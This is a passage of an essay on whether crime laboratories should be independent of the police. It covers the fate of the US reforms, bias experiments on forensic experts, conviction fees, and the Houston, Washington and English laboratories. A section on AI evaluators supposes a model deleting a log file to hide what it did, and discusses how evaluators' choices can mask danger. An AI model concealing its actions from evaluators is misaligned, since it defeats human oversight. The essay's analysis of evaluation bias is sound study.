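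Edwards addressed the broader complaint that laboratories needed resources rather than reorganisation. He agreed that they were short of money and staff, which made errors and backlogs more likely. But more staff would not supply missing research, enforceable standards or effective oversight. He listed laboratories' lack of autonomy among the field's weaknesses, along with poor training and the absence of mandatory accreditation. He also reminded senators that forensic scientists themselves had asked for the study. That is a good answer to anyone who saw the report as an outside attack, although the profession had asked for support and funding rather than new management.

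### What happened to the recommendations

*The National Commission on Forensic Science* (Epstein, 2018) describes how the proposed institute failed in Congress. In 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to create an Office of Forensic Science, with a board on which scientists would have a majority. The office would have been in the Department of Justice, under the Deputy Attorney General, even though the Academy's committee had said it should not be there. Even this compromise died in a congressional committee. Bills in 2012 and 2013 to set up a national research programme also failed.

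The Department of Justice then created an advisory body, the National Commission on Forensic Science, with NIST's help. It announced the commission in February 2013 and appointed the members about a year later. They included scientists, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, but few specialists in comparing fingerprints and similar patterns. The commission took a year and a half to agree on a definition of "forensic science", partly because some members doubted that all the disciplines were scientific.

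By its last meeting, the commission had adopted 43 documents, 20 of which made specific requests to the Attorney General. The department accepted some of these requests in part. For example, it agreed that its own laboratories should be accredited, except for those handling digital evidence, and that its prosecutors should use accredited laboratories where feasible. It never responded to others, including a request for rigorous proficiency testing in all its laboratories.

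One proposal that the department accepted only in part illustrates why the 2009 committee wanted an overseer outside the department. The commission proposed a code of ethics that required examiners to try to inform everyone concerned, including the defendant, if they learned of a serious breach affecting an earlier report. The department adopted the code but required examiners to tell only prosecutors. Defendants would then depend on prosecutors to pass the news on, and prosecutors in Massachusetts had withheld this kind of information about Sonja Farak.

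Attorney General Jeff Sessions declined to renew the commission's charter, and it disbanded in April 2017. The National District Attorneys Association welcomed the decision, complaining that the commission had too few state and local practitioners, was "dominated by the defense community" and had produced nothing significant. Epstein, a law professor who served on the commission, credits it with some real improvements and with changing the debate, but also sees significant failures. Courts took little notice of the commission. When Epstein searched in June 2017, he found one reported decision that mentioned it and 154 that mentioned the 2009 report. The recommendations he describes cover matters such as accreditation, testimony and ethics, and none would have moved a laboratory out of police control.

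The work on technical standards went to NIST, despite the committee's doubts about NIST. It runs the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, a network of expert groups that develop and review standards for the forensic disciplines. Edwards had criticised earlier working groups because nobody could enforce their standards or find out which laboratories followed them. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot force laboratories to adopt the new standards either. They take effect when a laboratory, an accrediting body or a state chooses to use them.

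Accreditation became normal without a national requirement. Brooks found that 90 percent of laboratories were accredited in at least one discipline in 2020, from 98 percent of state laboratories to 82 percent of municipal ones. In 2025, Lab Manager described separation as unfinished, in contrast to significant advances in standards, accreditation and research funding. Police departments could more easily accept these other reforms because they could improve their laboratories without giving them up.

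It is hard to say how many laboratories remain under law enforcement. For its *2020 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked what kind of agency had administrative oversight of each laboratory, with choices including law enforcement, a forensic science department, a prosecutor's office and a public health agency. But the main tables in Brooks's report on the census group laboratories or laboratory systems by level of government (113 state, 102 county, 71 municipal and 40 federal), and a state laboratory could belong to the state police or be independent. The best available guide is therefore still the committee's 2009 statement that law enforcement agencies ran the majority.

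The next census could provide a better one. The bureau planned to conduct its *2024 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* during 2025, and the new form defines administrative oversight as control over staffing and budgets. That definition fits the strict version of Recommendation 4 well. It would be much less useful for the softer version, because a police laboratory whose director freely set priorities would still count as a law enforcement laboratory if the department controlled its staffing and budget.

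## Do experts' findings lean towards the side they work for?

Experts' findings often lean towards the side they work for when the evidence leaves room for judgement. Experiments on forensic experts point to two separate causes. Contextual bias comes from what experts hear about a case. Adversarial allegiance comes from whom they work for, and it can affect experts who have seen only the relevant evidence. Taking a laboratory away from the police changes whom its scientists work for, but they may still hear the same things about a case.

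### What examiners hear about a case

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other experts confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used this well-known mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. All five had agreed to take part in an experiment within the following year, without knowing when.

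For each of five examiners, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had got wrong, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. One examiner still called the prints a match, three called them a definite non-match, and one decided there was too little information to tell.

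Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are. Nobody in the study re-examined old prints without hearing the story, so ordinary inconsistency might explain some of the changes. The story was also an unusually strong cue, since hearing it amounted to being told that the prints did not match. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and nobody else had changed their mind, roughly one in ten would still have been vulnerable. That is a fair argument that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in everyday work.

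Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, came closer to everyday work by using information that a detective might pass on. Over 48 trials, four of the six examiners changed a total of six of their own earlier decisions, and the other two were consistent throughout. When the researchers falsely suggested that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, examiners changed about 17 percent of their judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That rate is far below the four out of five in the Madrid study, but high for a method courts have treated as nearly infallible.

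Most of the changes came in difficult comparisons. Dror's group had found the same pattern among university students, who were more likely to see a match after reading emotional material about a crime, but only when the prints were unclear.

DNA analysis also involves judgement when a sample contains DNA from several people. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used data from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required further evidence to support his testimony. The original analysts, who knew this, reported that they could not exclude one of the men he had named as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian showed the same data, without the background, to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive,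 and one agreed with the original analysts.

The 17 analysts worked under the same guidelines and still disagreed, which is good evidence that interpreting a DNA mixture is partly subjective. The evidence of bias is weaker, because Dror and Hampikian did not decide at random who would hear about the plea deal. They compared their volunteers with the few people who had handled the real case, who may have differed in training or in the rules they followed. The two researchers acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework, but some later authors describe the study as if it had shown that knowing about the plea deal changed analysts' opinions.

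Contextual bias can mislead a court even when the examiner's conclusion is correct. Dror, McCormack and Epstein, in *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court*, give the example of a fingerprint examiner who knows that DNA has already identified the suspect. If that knowledge sways the examiner, the jury counts the DNA evidence twice, because the fingerprint finding seems independent of the DNA but was influenced by it.

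### The dispute over children's deaths

Contextual bias is harder to define when an expert needs some of the context. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* points out that a forensic pathologist often cannot tell an accident from a homicide without knowing the circumstances of the death. This was part of the difficulty with a study that Dror and six co-authors published in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in February 2021.

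The study examined Nevada death certificates for children under six. Officials were more likely to have recorded a homicide than an accident when the child was Black, according to a summary in *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records*. Those records cannot establish bias on their own, because the deaths may have differed. The study therefore also included an experiment with 133 medical examiners and forensic pathologists, as New Thinking reported. Some read about a Black child brought to hospital by the mother's boyfriend, and others about a white child brought in by a grandmother. Participants were more likely to call the Black child's death a homicide, according to Science's *The Bias Hunter*.

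The experiment changed the child's race and the caretaker together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. If it was the caretaker, some pathologists would say they had used relevant information, because they believe that boyfriends harm children more often than grandmothers do. But police and jurors can also take the caretaker into account, so a pathologist who does so may cause the same double counting as the fingerprint examiner who knows about the DNA.

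Critics also objected to the sample. James Gill, then president of the National Association of Medical Examiners, argued that some respondents might not have been board-certified forensic pathologists. *Authors' Response to Peterson et al Commentary* (Dror, Melinek and colleagues, 2021) quotes other critics, who complained that the association already had a procedure for reaching its members, meant to keep survey samples complete and unbiased. These are good reasons not to apply the result to all forensic pathologists, but they do not explain why the two versions of the case drew different answers. One of the study's authors, writing in For the Defense, replied that Gill's objection rested on a myth about training, and pointed out that some of the loudest critics were then serving as experts for Derek Chauvin, the police officer on trial for murdering George Floyd. That work may be evidence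 of the critics' interests, but it does not answer their arguments.

The association twice asked the journal to retract the paper. The editor sought investigations from the publisher's integrity group, the Committee on Publication Ethics and a university review board, and none found grounds for retraction, as Forensic Magazine reported in *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study*. The paper was not retracted, but because race and caretaker changed together, it is weaker evidence than the fingerprint studies, despite having many more participants.

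### Whom the expert works for

Experts in real trials often support the side that hired them, but this may only mean that lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. To rule that out, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score out of 40 for traits such as lack of remorse, and relies heavily on the expert's judgement. The Static-99 relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record. About three weeks later, 108 of the trainees returned for what they believed was a real consulting job. In a 15-minute briefing on the work, a lawyer told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the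 other half that he represented the defence. Everyone then scored the same offenders from the same files. The job paid $400, and the lawyer hinted at more work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with the largest gap at 0.85 standard deviations. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored about three points higher on the PCL-R. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92 percent of the time. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 percent of pairs the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, which normal variation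 would produce in fewer than 3 percent. Experts usually treat a score of 30 or more as the danger zone, so six points can matter a great deal. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

This is the strongest experiment of its kind described here. The participants were practising professionals randomly assigned to a side, and only four guessed that the job was fake. But the lawyer's visit combined a sense of being on a team, a one-sided account of the work, and the hope of future income, so we can't tell which of these had the effect. There was also no neutral group, so the gap could have come from the prosecution's experts, the defence's or both. Murrie pointed out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not everyone leaned towards their side. There should also be much less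 room for allegiance in testing a powder for cocaine than in scoring an offender's personality.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, more than half of them students, to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants were randomly told that they were working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 and only just statistically significant. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments, by different teams, that used the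 same letters of instruction. Only one of the two teams found that participants leaned towards the side they were told they worked for.

Ambiguity seems to explain some of this variation, as it does with contextual bias. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a simulated abuse case in which allegiance among 100 experts on witness suggestibility depended on features of the evidence. Experts can also favour their side in how they present a result. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of experts who used a later version of the Static-99. How they reported and interpreted scores appeared to depend on which side usually hired them.

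Experts rarely see this bias in themselves. When Murrie and Boccaccini showed participants how their scores compared, those in the public sector thought private practitioners would be more vulnerable, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. A professional's sincere assurance of objectivity is therefore weak evidence of it.

### Why experts for the defence lean too

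The bias in these experiments could favour either side. Murrie's participants scored offenders as less dangerous when they thought the defence was paying. In the Madrid study, the misleading story pushed examiners towards clearing a suspect they had once identified.

Some experts decide which side they will work for before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed forensic psychologists about capital cases and analysed answers from 206 who worked in places with the death penalty. Eighteen of them, or 9 percent, would accept such cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Another 20 percent would refuse all capital cases. Both groups tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for anyone, so the experts available to prosecutors may support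 it more than the profession as a whole does. Neal measured attitudes and willingness to work, not findings, so the survey doesn't show whether experts' reports are slanted.

### What a new parent agency would change

Detectives can pass the same information to an independent laboratory as to a police one. Preventing contextual bias requires controlling what information reaches the examiner, which a police laboratory could do and an independent one might neglect. Separation might reduce casual conversation between detectives and scientists, but only as a side effect.

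Separation has a better chance of reducing adversarial allegiance, because a scientist whose promotion and budget no longer depend on a police chief has one less reason to please the police. But Murrie's experiment suggests that this may not be enough. His participants were not employees of either side, yet 15 minutes with a lawyer and a modest fee shifted their scores. Scientists at an independent laboratory who spend years preparing for trials with the same prosecutors could come to feel like part of the prosecution team. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared scientists with different employers.

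### Fees for convictions

Some American crime laboratories have had a financial interest in convictions. In a 2013 paper, Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks described laws under which courts charge convicted people a fee that helps fund the laboratory. In North Carolina the fee was $600, according to Reason's *Crime Labs Have Financial Incentives for False Positives on DUI Tests*. The Acadiana laboratory in Louisiana received $10 for each guilty plea or verdict. In a passage of the paper reposted by the law firm Komorn Law, Ray Wickenheiser calls these court costs the laboratory's only stable source of funding.

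In *Due Process and Ethics*, Behan and Sapir (2019) listed 17 states with laws that authorised such fees. The exact number is uncertain, because Reason gave 14 and Behan and Sapir's list does not include Louisiana. Tennessee collected more than $22 million over 11 years from drunk-driving convictions alone, and in 2018 its Supreme Court held the arrangement constitutional. Behan and Sapir, both lawyers, knew of no other state that had ruled on the question, and they consider the fees unethical whatever the courts decide.

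The conviction fees are well documented, but their effect on test results is an inference. Behan and Sapir write that laboratory staff's testimony is "indelibly tainted", but they do not show that laboratories with these fees report more positive results than others. Reason also repeats Koppl and Sacks's warning that an error rate of 3 percent could imprison 33,000 innocent people a year, but that figure is hypothetical and does not measure errors caused by the fees.

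The effect in any one case may be small, because the money goes to the laboratory, not the analyst, and a conviction usually depends on more than a laboratory report. But a blood test below the legal alcohol limit may end a drunk-driving case and bring in no money, and staff know that their jobs depend on the budget. Researchers could test for an effect by having an outside laboratory reanalyse borderline samples from before and after a state introduced a fee.

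Virginia is on the list of 17, even though its state laboratory is independent of the police. So reformers who take a laboratory out of a police department also need to ask where its new budget comes from.

### Where AI evaluators use judgement

Much less is known about AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how contextual bias, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect evaluators' judgement, and suggest building on studies of auditors and other professionals. One such experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, tell half that the developer had commissioned the work and half that a regulator had, and compare their findings.

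Until there are results, the best guide to bias is how much discretion the work involves. In forensic science, bias seems to grow with ambiguity. If the same is true of AI evaluation, evaluators should be vulnerable at several points. The list below is inferred from the nature of the work, not from evidence of what evaluators do.

| Judgement | Makes a model look safer | Makes a model look more dangerous |
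|---|---|---|
| How hard to push the model to show an ability | A few attempts with simple instructions | Many attempts with expert help and better tools |
| How to explain a failed attempt | The model cannot do the task | The test was faulty and needs repeating |
| How to grade an ambiguous transcript | The model misunderstood | The model was being deceptive |
| When to stop testing | After several reassuring results | After the first alarming result |
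| How to word the conclusion | "We found no evidence of danger" | "We could not rule out danger" |

The number of attempts an evaluator makes can by itself decide the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of independent attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while one who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance. Both could honestly report what they saw. The right number of attempts depends on how persistent a real attacker would be, so there may be no agreed number. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the developer could then stop early without breaking any rule.

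Grading a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, can be like judging a smudged fingerprint. If a model deletes a log file halfway through a task, it may have been tidying up or hiding what it had done. An evaluator who has already heard the developer's innocent explanation may find it more convincing than one who reads the transcript first. Evaluators still need some context, which makes them more like forensic pathologists than fingerprint examiners. They have to know about a model's safeguards and earlier failures to test it properly, but they do not need to know how much a delay would cost the developer.

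Choosing when to stop testing can produce misleading findings even if every test is sound. An evaluator who repeats only the tests with alarming results, and accepts the first reassuring result, will report too few problems. Fred Zain did something similar when he reported only the blood test that pointed to Robert Parsons. An AI evaluator could also report selectively in good faith, by assuming that surprising results are mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plans before testing and justify any later changes, which would at least make selective reporting visible.

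AI evaluators may also choose sides before they start, as some of Neal's psychologists did. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Evaluators and developers often have the same social circles and similar ideas about the risks of AI. An evaluator with friends at a company may be too quick to accept its explanations, while one who took up the work out of fear of AI may be too quick to see deception. Payment could also bias evaluators in either direction. Needing repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, and a bonus for each failure found would act much like a conviction fee. Kalkar and colleagues oppose both arrangements.

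## What happened to laboratories that were taken out of police hands?

Houston and Washington, D.C., both took their crime laboratories away from the police in the 2010s. Houston's became one of the most respected in the United States, while Washington's lost its accreditation. England and Wales had kept most of its laboratories outside police forces for decades, but the government turned the national service into a business, closed it in 2012 and left private companies to compete for police contracts. Police forces have since moved much of the work in-house. In all three places, how well the laboratories did depended heavily on who paid for them and who could catch their mistakes.

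### Houston's independent corporation

The Houston police asked for an independent laboratory to replace their own, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Educational Resources*. The city created the center in 2012, and its board spent two years planning the handover with the city and the police. The center took charge on April 3, 2014, according to the center's *Board of Directors*. It also took over the crime scene unit, so its staff now collect much of the evidence they examine.

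The center is legally a local government corporation, which the City of Houston describes as an independent, nonprofit business entity with its own directors, officers and employees. The mayor appoints nine directors, the city council confirms them, and they meet in public. Directors serve three-year terms, and nobody can remove them early except for intentional, unlawful behavior directly related to the job. The police chief therefore has no authority over the laboratory's director, and a mayor who dislikes a finding cannot dismiss the board.

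The center is more independent of the police than of the city. Most of its money comes from the city, whose police department is its main customer, and a mayor can decline to reappoint a director whose term has ended. But a city council, which has to weigh the laboratory's budget against its other spending, is not trying to win a particular case.

The founding board included George Rodriguez, who had been convicted partly because of the old laboratory's bad serology, and Nicole Casarez, a lawyer who had helped free an innocent man from death row. The board hired Peter Stout, a scientist, to run the laboratory. By 2022 the laboratory had 212 employees, according to the Texas Observer's *How Peter Stout Turned Around Houston’s Crime Lab* (2022).

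Stout has used his independence to turn down work. The local district attorney relied on an examiner from the sheriff's department to prove that a defendant had earlier convictions. The examiner took the defendant's fingerprints and compared them by eye with paper records from old cases against someone of the same name, knowing which answer the prosecutor needed. When the sheriff's department suggested that the center's examiners do these comparisons, Stout refused and called the procedure "wrongheaded". The board also declined to take over the police department's polygraph tests because it thought they had too little scientific merit.

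A scientist employed by the police could have raised the same objections only with superior officers, who had overruled the old laboratory's managers before. The fingerprint episode is probably the clearest example of something an independent laboratory can do more easily than a police one.

Refusing work also has drawbacks. The center does not compare hairs or clothing fibers, which Stout considers expensive to do properly and prone to cause wrongful convictions. But in England, textile fibers helped solve the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed by a racist gang in 1993, and forensic scientists there worry about losing the skill. An independent laboratory can still misjudge which methods are worth keeping.

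The evidence on costs is incomplete. Stout estimates that the center's blind tests alone cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year. For comparison, Rodriguez settled his lawsuit for $3.1 million, and Texas paid him another $1 million. Preventing one such conviction every few years would cover the cost of the tests, but nobody can count how many convictions the tests have prevented.

The center also publishes its procedures and records of quality problems, so outsiders can see errors that a police laboratory might keep in its files. A low count of past errors is therefore a poor benchmark, because a laboratory that looks harder for errors and discloses more of them will appear to get worse, at least for a while.

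It is harder to tell whether the center works faster than its predecessor. It inherited backlogs from the police, and Hurricane Harvey and the pandemic then disrupted the county's courts, so a simple comparison of waiting times before and after 2014 would mean little. Some of the repairs, including Bromwich's investigation and the police laboratory's accreditation, also came before the split. The later improvement came with new leadership and heavy spending on quality control, and separation may have helped mainly by making those changes easier.

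Few places have copied Houston. In 2022 the center was still the only independent laboratory of its kind in Texas. A year earlier, Austin had prepared to separate its laboratory from the police, but it reversed course because of a state law that penalized cities for "defunding" their police. Moving a laboratory out of a police department also moves its budget, which can look like a cut to police funding even if the city spends the same amount on forensic science. The Texas Observer reported that Austin's officials later recommitted to the plan.

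### Washington's independent department

Washington, D.C., gave its new laboratory much of what the 2009 committee had wanted. A 2011 law created the Department of Forensic Sciences as a city agency outside the police department, and it opened in October 2012 in a new building that cost about $220 million. The mayor appointed its director with the city council's approval, and a Science Advisory Board that included outside scientists reviewed its methods. The laboratory still got into serious trouble twice in its first nine years.

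The first crisis concerned DNA mixtures, which are samples containing DNA from several people. Early in 2015, the federal prosecutors who handle most serious adult crime in Washington stopped sending DNA evidence to the laboratory, after experts they had hired found errors in how its analysts interpreted these mixtures. Mayor Muriel Bowser ordered an audit, and in April the laboratory's accrediting body, ANAB, told it to suspend DNA casework. The auditors faulted the laboratory's procedures and its analysts' competence. The director, Max Houck, resigned within days, and DNA work did not resume until 2016.

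Part of this was a dispute about method. Experts can disagree about DNA mixtures, as Dror and Hampikian's 17 analysts did. A laboratory is entitled to reject a prosecutor's preferred method, and an independent one should be able to win the argument if it is right. But auditors who did not work for the prosecutors found against the laboratory.

The second crisis began with firearms evidence. The laboratory's examiners had reported that cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 came from the same gun. Experts hired by prosecutors later concluded that they came from different guns. In March 2021 prosecutors told a court that the laboratory's examiners had looked again and agreed with those experts, but that managers had arranged for the official result to be "inconclusive". ANAB investigated, suspended the laboratory's accreditation in April and withdrew it in May. Jenifer Smith, who had succeeded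 Houck, resigned, and the city had to send evidence to outside laboratories.

The original error had favoured the prosecution, since it tied two killings together, yet prosecutors exposed it. They had good reason to, because a false match could have been discredited at trial or convicted the wrong person. They also had the money to hire their own experts and the standing to be heard, and few defendants have either. But prosecutors cannot be relied on to keep a laboratory accurate, because they are more likely to pay for a second opinion when a finding causes them trouble than when it helps them.

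Separation from the police did not protect the examiners from their own managers. If the prosecutors' account is right, people inside the laboratory knew the correct answer, and the pressure to hide it came from superiors who wanted to avoid embarrassment, not from detectives. Neither ANAB, which accredited the laboratory the whole time the firearms problem was developing, nor the advisory board uncovered the problem. Both depended heavily on what the laboratory's managers told them.

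The department was also less independent than it looked, because its director still answered to the mayor, who was responsible for the police as well. In 2022 the D.C. Council passed a law to make the department independent of the mayor. By the end of 2023 the laboratory had regained accreditation for DNA and drug analysis, but not for firearms analysis, where the second crisis had started.

### How England and Wales lost a national service

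By the 1960s England and Wales had nine main forensic laboratories. The Metropolitan Police ran one in London, and the other eight belonged to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. These eight became known as the Forensic Science Service. Its scientists led the field internationally for years, especially in DNA profiling, according to the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science's *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025). An all-party parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice set up the commission.

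Police forces did not pay for each test, so they had little reason to limit their requests, and backlogs grew. In 1989 a parliamentary committee found that the service could not meet demand and supported charging for its work. The service became a semi-independent government agency in 1991 and began billing police forces directly. The forces now had their own forensic budgets and could choose what to buy and from whom. They bought less, and between 1989–90 and 1994–95 attendance at crime scenes fell by half.

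Charging also let in competitors, which hired scientists who had lost their jobs at the service or disliked its new culture. The service became a government-owned company in 2005 and received a £50 million grant in 2008 to help it cut costs. By 2010 ministers said it was losing £2 million a month, a figure that a parliamentary committee later called flawed. In March 2012 the government closed the service, which had recently held about 60 percent of the market, at an estimated cost of £78 million. England and Wales became the first country to rely on a fully commercial forensic sector.

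In the late 1990s and early 2000s, private laboratories cleared backlogs, cut prices and turnaround times, and helped solve long-unsolved murders. These early gains suggest that private ownership did not by itself cause the later decline. The Westminster Commission still regards a healthy competitive market as the best way to supply forensic science, but its view deserves some caution because its co-chair, Angela Gallop, founded one of the first large private competitors to the Forensic Science Service.

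### A market with one kind of customer

To buy forensic work by contract, police forces had to break it into tests with prices. That is fairly easy for a routine drug test but much harder for a murder, where a scientist may need to work out which of 50 items to examine, in what order, and what the results mean together. The contracts therefore favoured cheap, standard tests, such as DNA profiling, over interpretation, such as working out how the DNA got there.

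Laboratories then competed hard on price. Some tests cost more to perform than the police paid, and laboratories made up the difference on tests they sold in bulk, such as DNA profiles. Police forces usually assumed any accredited laboratory was good enough, so the cheapest bid tended to win. A laboratory that spent more on training or double-checking would have had higher costs and no obvious way to prove its results were better.

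Laboratories that lost police contracts had no other large customer to turn to. Defence lawyers buy some forensic work, but legal aid pays for most of it at low rates, and the Legal Aid Agency asks them for three competing quotes. The remaining customers were the 43 police forces, whose budgets all came under pressure after 2010. The managing director of Cellmark, then one of the largest laboratories, told a House of Lords inquiry in 2019 that prices had fallen by 30 or 40 percent in six or seven years. Eurofins, another large laboratory, reported falls of 70 to 90 percent in some areas over a longer period.

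At the same time, the police were doing more of the work themselves. A later UK parliamentary committee recalled a 2011 committee's warning that the police customer was "increasingly becoming the competitor". The table shows how the balance changed. The amounts for police in-house work are calculated from the totals and shares in the sources.

| Year | Total police spending on forensics | In-house | Outside laboratories | Outside share |
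|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £355 million | £165 million | £190 million | 54% |
| 2010 | £319 million | £180 million | £138 million | 44% |
| About 2025 | £550 million | £460 million | £90 million | 16% |

The figures do not allow for inflation, and the definition of forensic work has probably widened as police examine more phones and computers, but the change is still striking. The 2005 and 2010 figures come from the Westminster Commission, and the 2025 figures come from evidence Sarah Jones, the policing minister, gave to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

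In-house work often looks cheaper than it is. A police laboratory may use police premises without paying rent, and some forces put off paying for accreditation. Private laboratories had to include both costs in their prices. Cellmark's managing director told the commission that they also had to keep accredited staff for services that a contract required but the police might never order.

The private laboratories began to fail. Key Forensic Services needed a £1.8 million rescue loan from the Mayor of London's office in 2018, and the administrators warned that its collapse could lock away or destroy evidence in thousands of cases. Cellmark later came close to insolvency, and Eurofins bought it. The competition regulator allowed the deal because it thought Cellmark would have left the market anyway. Eurofins now does more than 85 percent of the forensic work that police outsource. The Westminster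 Commission estimated that a 10 percent fall in demand would still push Eurofins's forensic business into a loss.

Dependence on the police also discouraged laboratories from complaining. A company that said publicly that the police paid too little to support good work would be criticising its main customer and alarming its investors. The commission thought a laboratory could lose business by complaining too loudly. It documented indirect harm, including lost skills, little spare capacity and a reluctance to take on slow or complicated cases, but it did not show that any laboratory changed a result to keep a contract.

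This part of the forensic record most resembles the position of commercial AI evaluators, though the comparison is an inference. A few developers buy most of the evaluations, and some also run their own evaluation teams. An evaluator that no developer manages could still have to compete on price and speed while its customers move the interesting work in-house.

The market has also been slow. In 2020 one police force could submit only nine roadside drug samples a month because its laboratory had limited capacity. More recently, inspectors described a force whose new contract cost 20 percent more, while some results took 12 months or longer. The force could pay extra for faster service.

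### Randox and the Forensic Science Regulator

Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester, tested blood and other samples for drugs. In January 2017 it told Greater Manchester Police that its data might have been manipulated. Staff were suspected of altering quality control data, the results from samples with known contents that show whether a batch of tests has worked. If those results are false, nobody can rely on the rest of the batch, even if many of its results are correct.

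That November, the government said about 10,000 cases might be affected. Roughly three-quarters involved traffic offences, mainly drug driving, and others involved violent or sexual crimes and unexplained deaths. Police forces across England and Wales had to send samples for retesting, which took up scarce capacity at other toxicology laboratories. By the end of 2018, courts had overturned more than 40 drug-driving convictions.

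Randox was an accredited private company with no police managers, yet the suspected manipulation there resembled what Missy Woods did in Colorado's police laboratory. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but the case does not prove it, since analysts on public salaries have taken similar shortcuts. The scale of the damage had more to do with the market, because one laboratory held contracts with many police forces and its failure affected the whole country.

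The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales originally had no legal power to make laboratories follow its standards. Parliament passed a law in 2021 to change that, and the regulator's statutory code took effect in October 2023. The code covers both police and private laboratories and requires independence, impartiality and integrity. The regulator can now investigate a laboratory, issue a compliance notice and ask the High Court to enforce it. A criminal court can also take a breach of the code into account when it considers the evidence.

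Police forces have responded to these powers. Home Office officials pointed to the regulator's recent intervention over methods of estimating a vehicle's speed. But *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026) reports that the regulator had only 14 staff and a budget that covered little more than their pay. The regulator also faces a difficult choice with the biggest offenders, because shutting down work at Eurofins could leave most police forces without a laboratory, and closing a police laboratory could stall that force's investigations. Baroness Young, a member of the Lords committee, raised this problem with Jones, who replied that the regulator had "some teeth".

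If a laboratory fails, the regulator needs other laboratories that can take its work. England's regulator gained its legal powers just as such laboratories were disappearing.

### Back towards the police

In June 2025 the Westminster Commission said the whole forensic sector was in a "graveyard spiral". As private laboratories weakened, police forces took more work in-house, which left the laboratories with less business and weakened them further. The commission asked the police to immediately stop expanding their own forensic services. In the longer term, it wanted independent scientists to take over all forensic work, including crime scenes, fingerprints and digital evidence, but it did not want to bring back the old Forensic Science Service.

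The commission objected to police laboratories partly because of bias and partly because of how they were managed. Witnesses described scientists supervised by police officers with no scientific background. Officers often held these posts briefly on their way to promotion, and filling the posts with officers blocked the scientists' careers. West Virginia's serologists had worked under similar arrangements in the 1980s.

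Jones disagreed about separation. Before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in January 2026, she argued that forensic science could be unbiased without being completely separate from policing, and cited Finland, where it comes under the police. She expected four things to protect scientists' independence: national training, accreditation, the regulator's code, and a national team they could take concerns to. When the committee asked about the risks of a separate service, she named none and said that England might eventually have such a service.

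Her case is reasonable, since training and enforceable standards could help any laboratory and the troubles in Washington show that separation alone is not enough. But Jones also told the committee that the government did not know how much police forces spent on forensics, how long the delays were or how the work was divided between police and private laboratories. Without that information, the ministry can hardly tell whether its safeguards are working.

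Later that month the government published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, on police reform. The UK government's *White paper sets out reforms to policing* describes the plans as the largest changes to policing in two centuries. They include a National Police Service, which would take over forensics from the 43 local forces. According to The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026), the government put the number of police forensic staff at about 4,000 and expected to save money by buying equipment nationally. The new body will be a police force, and the government intends a police officer, the National Police Commissioner, to direct its staff. A national forensic service would therefore return after more than 20 years, under police control.

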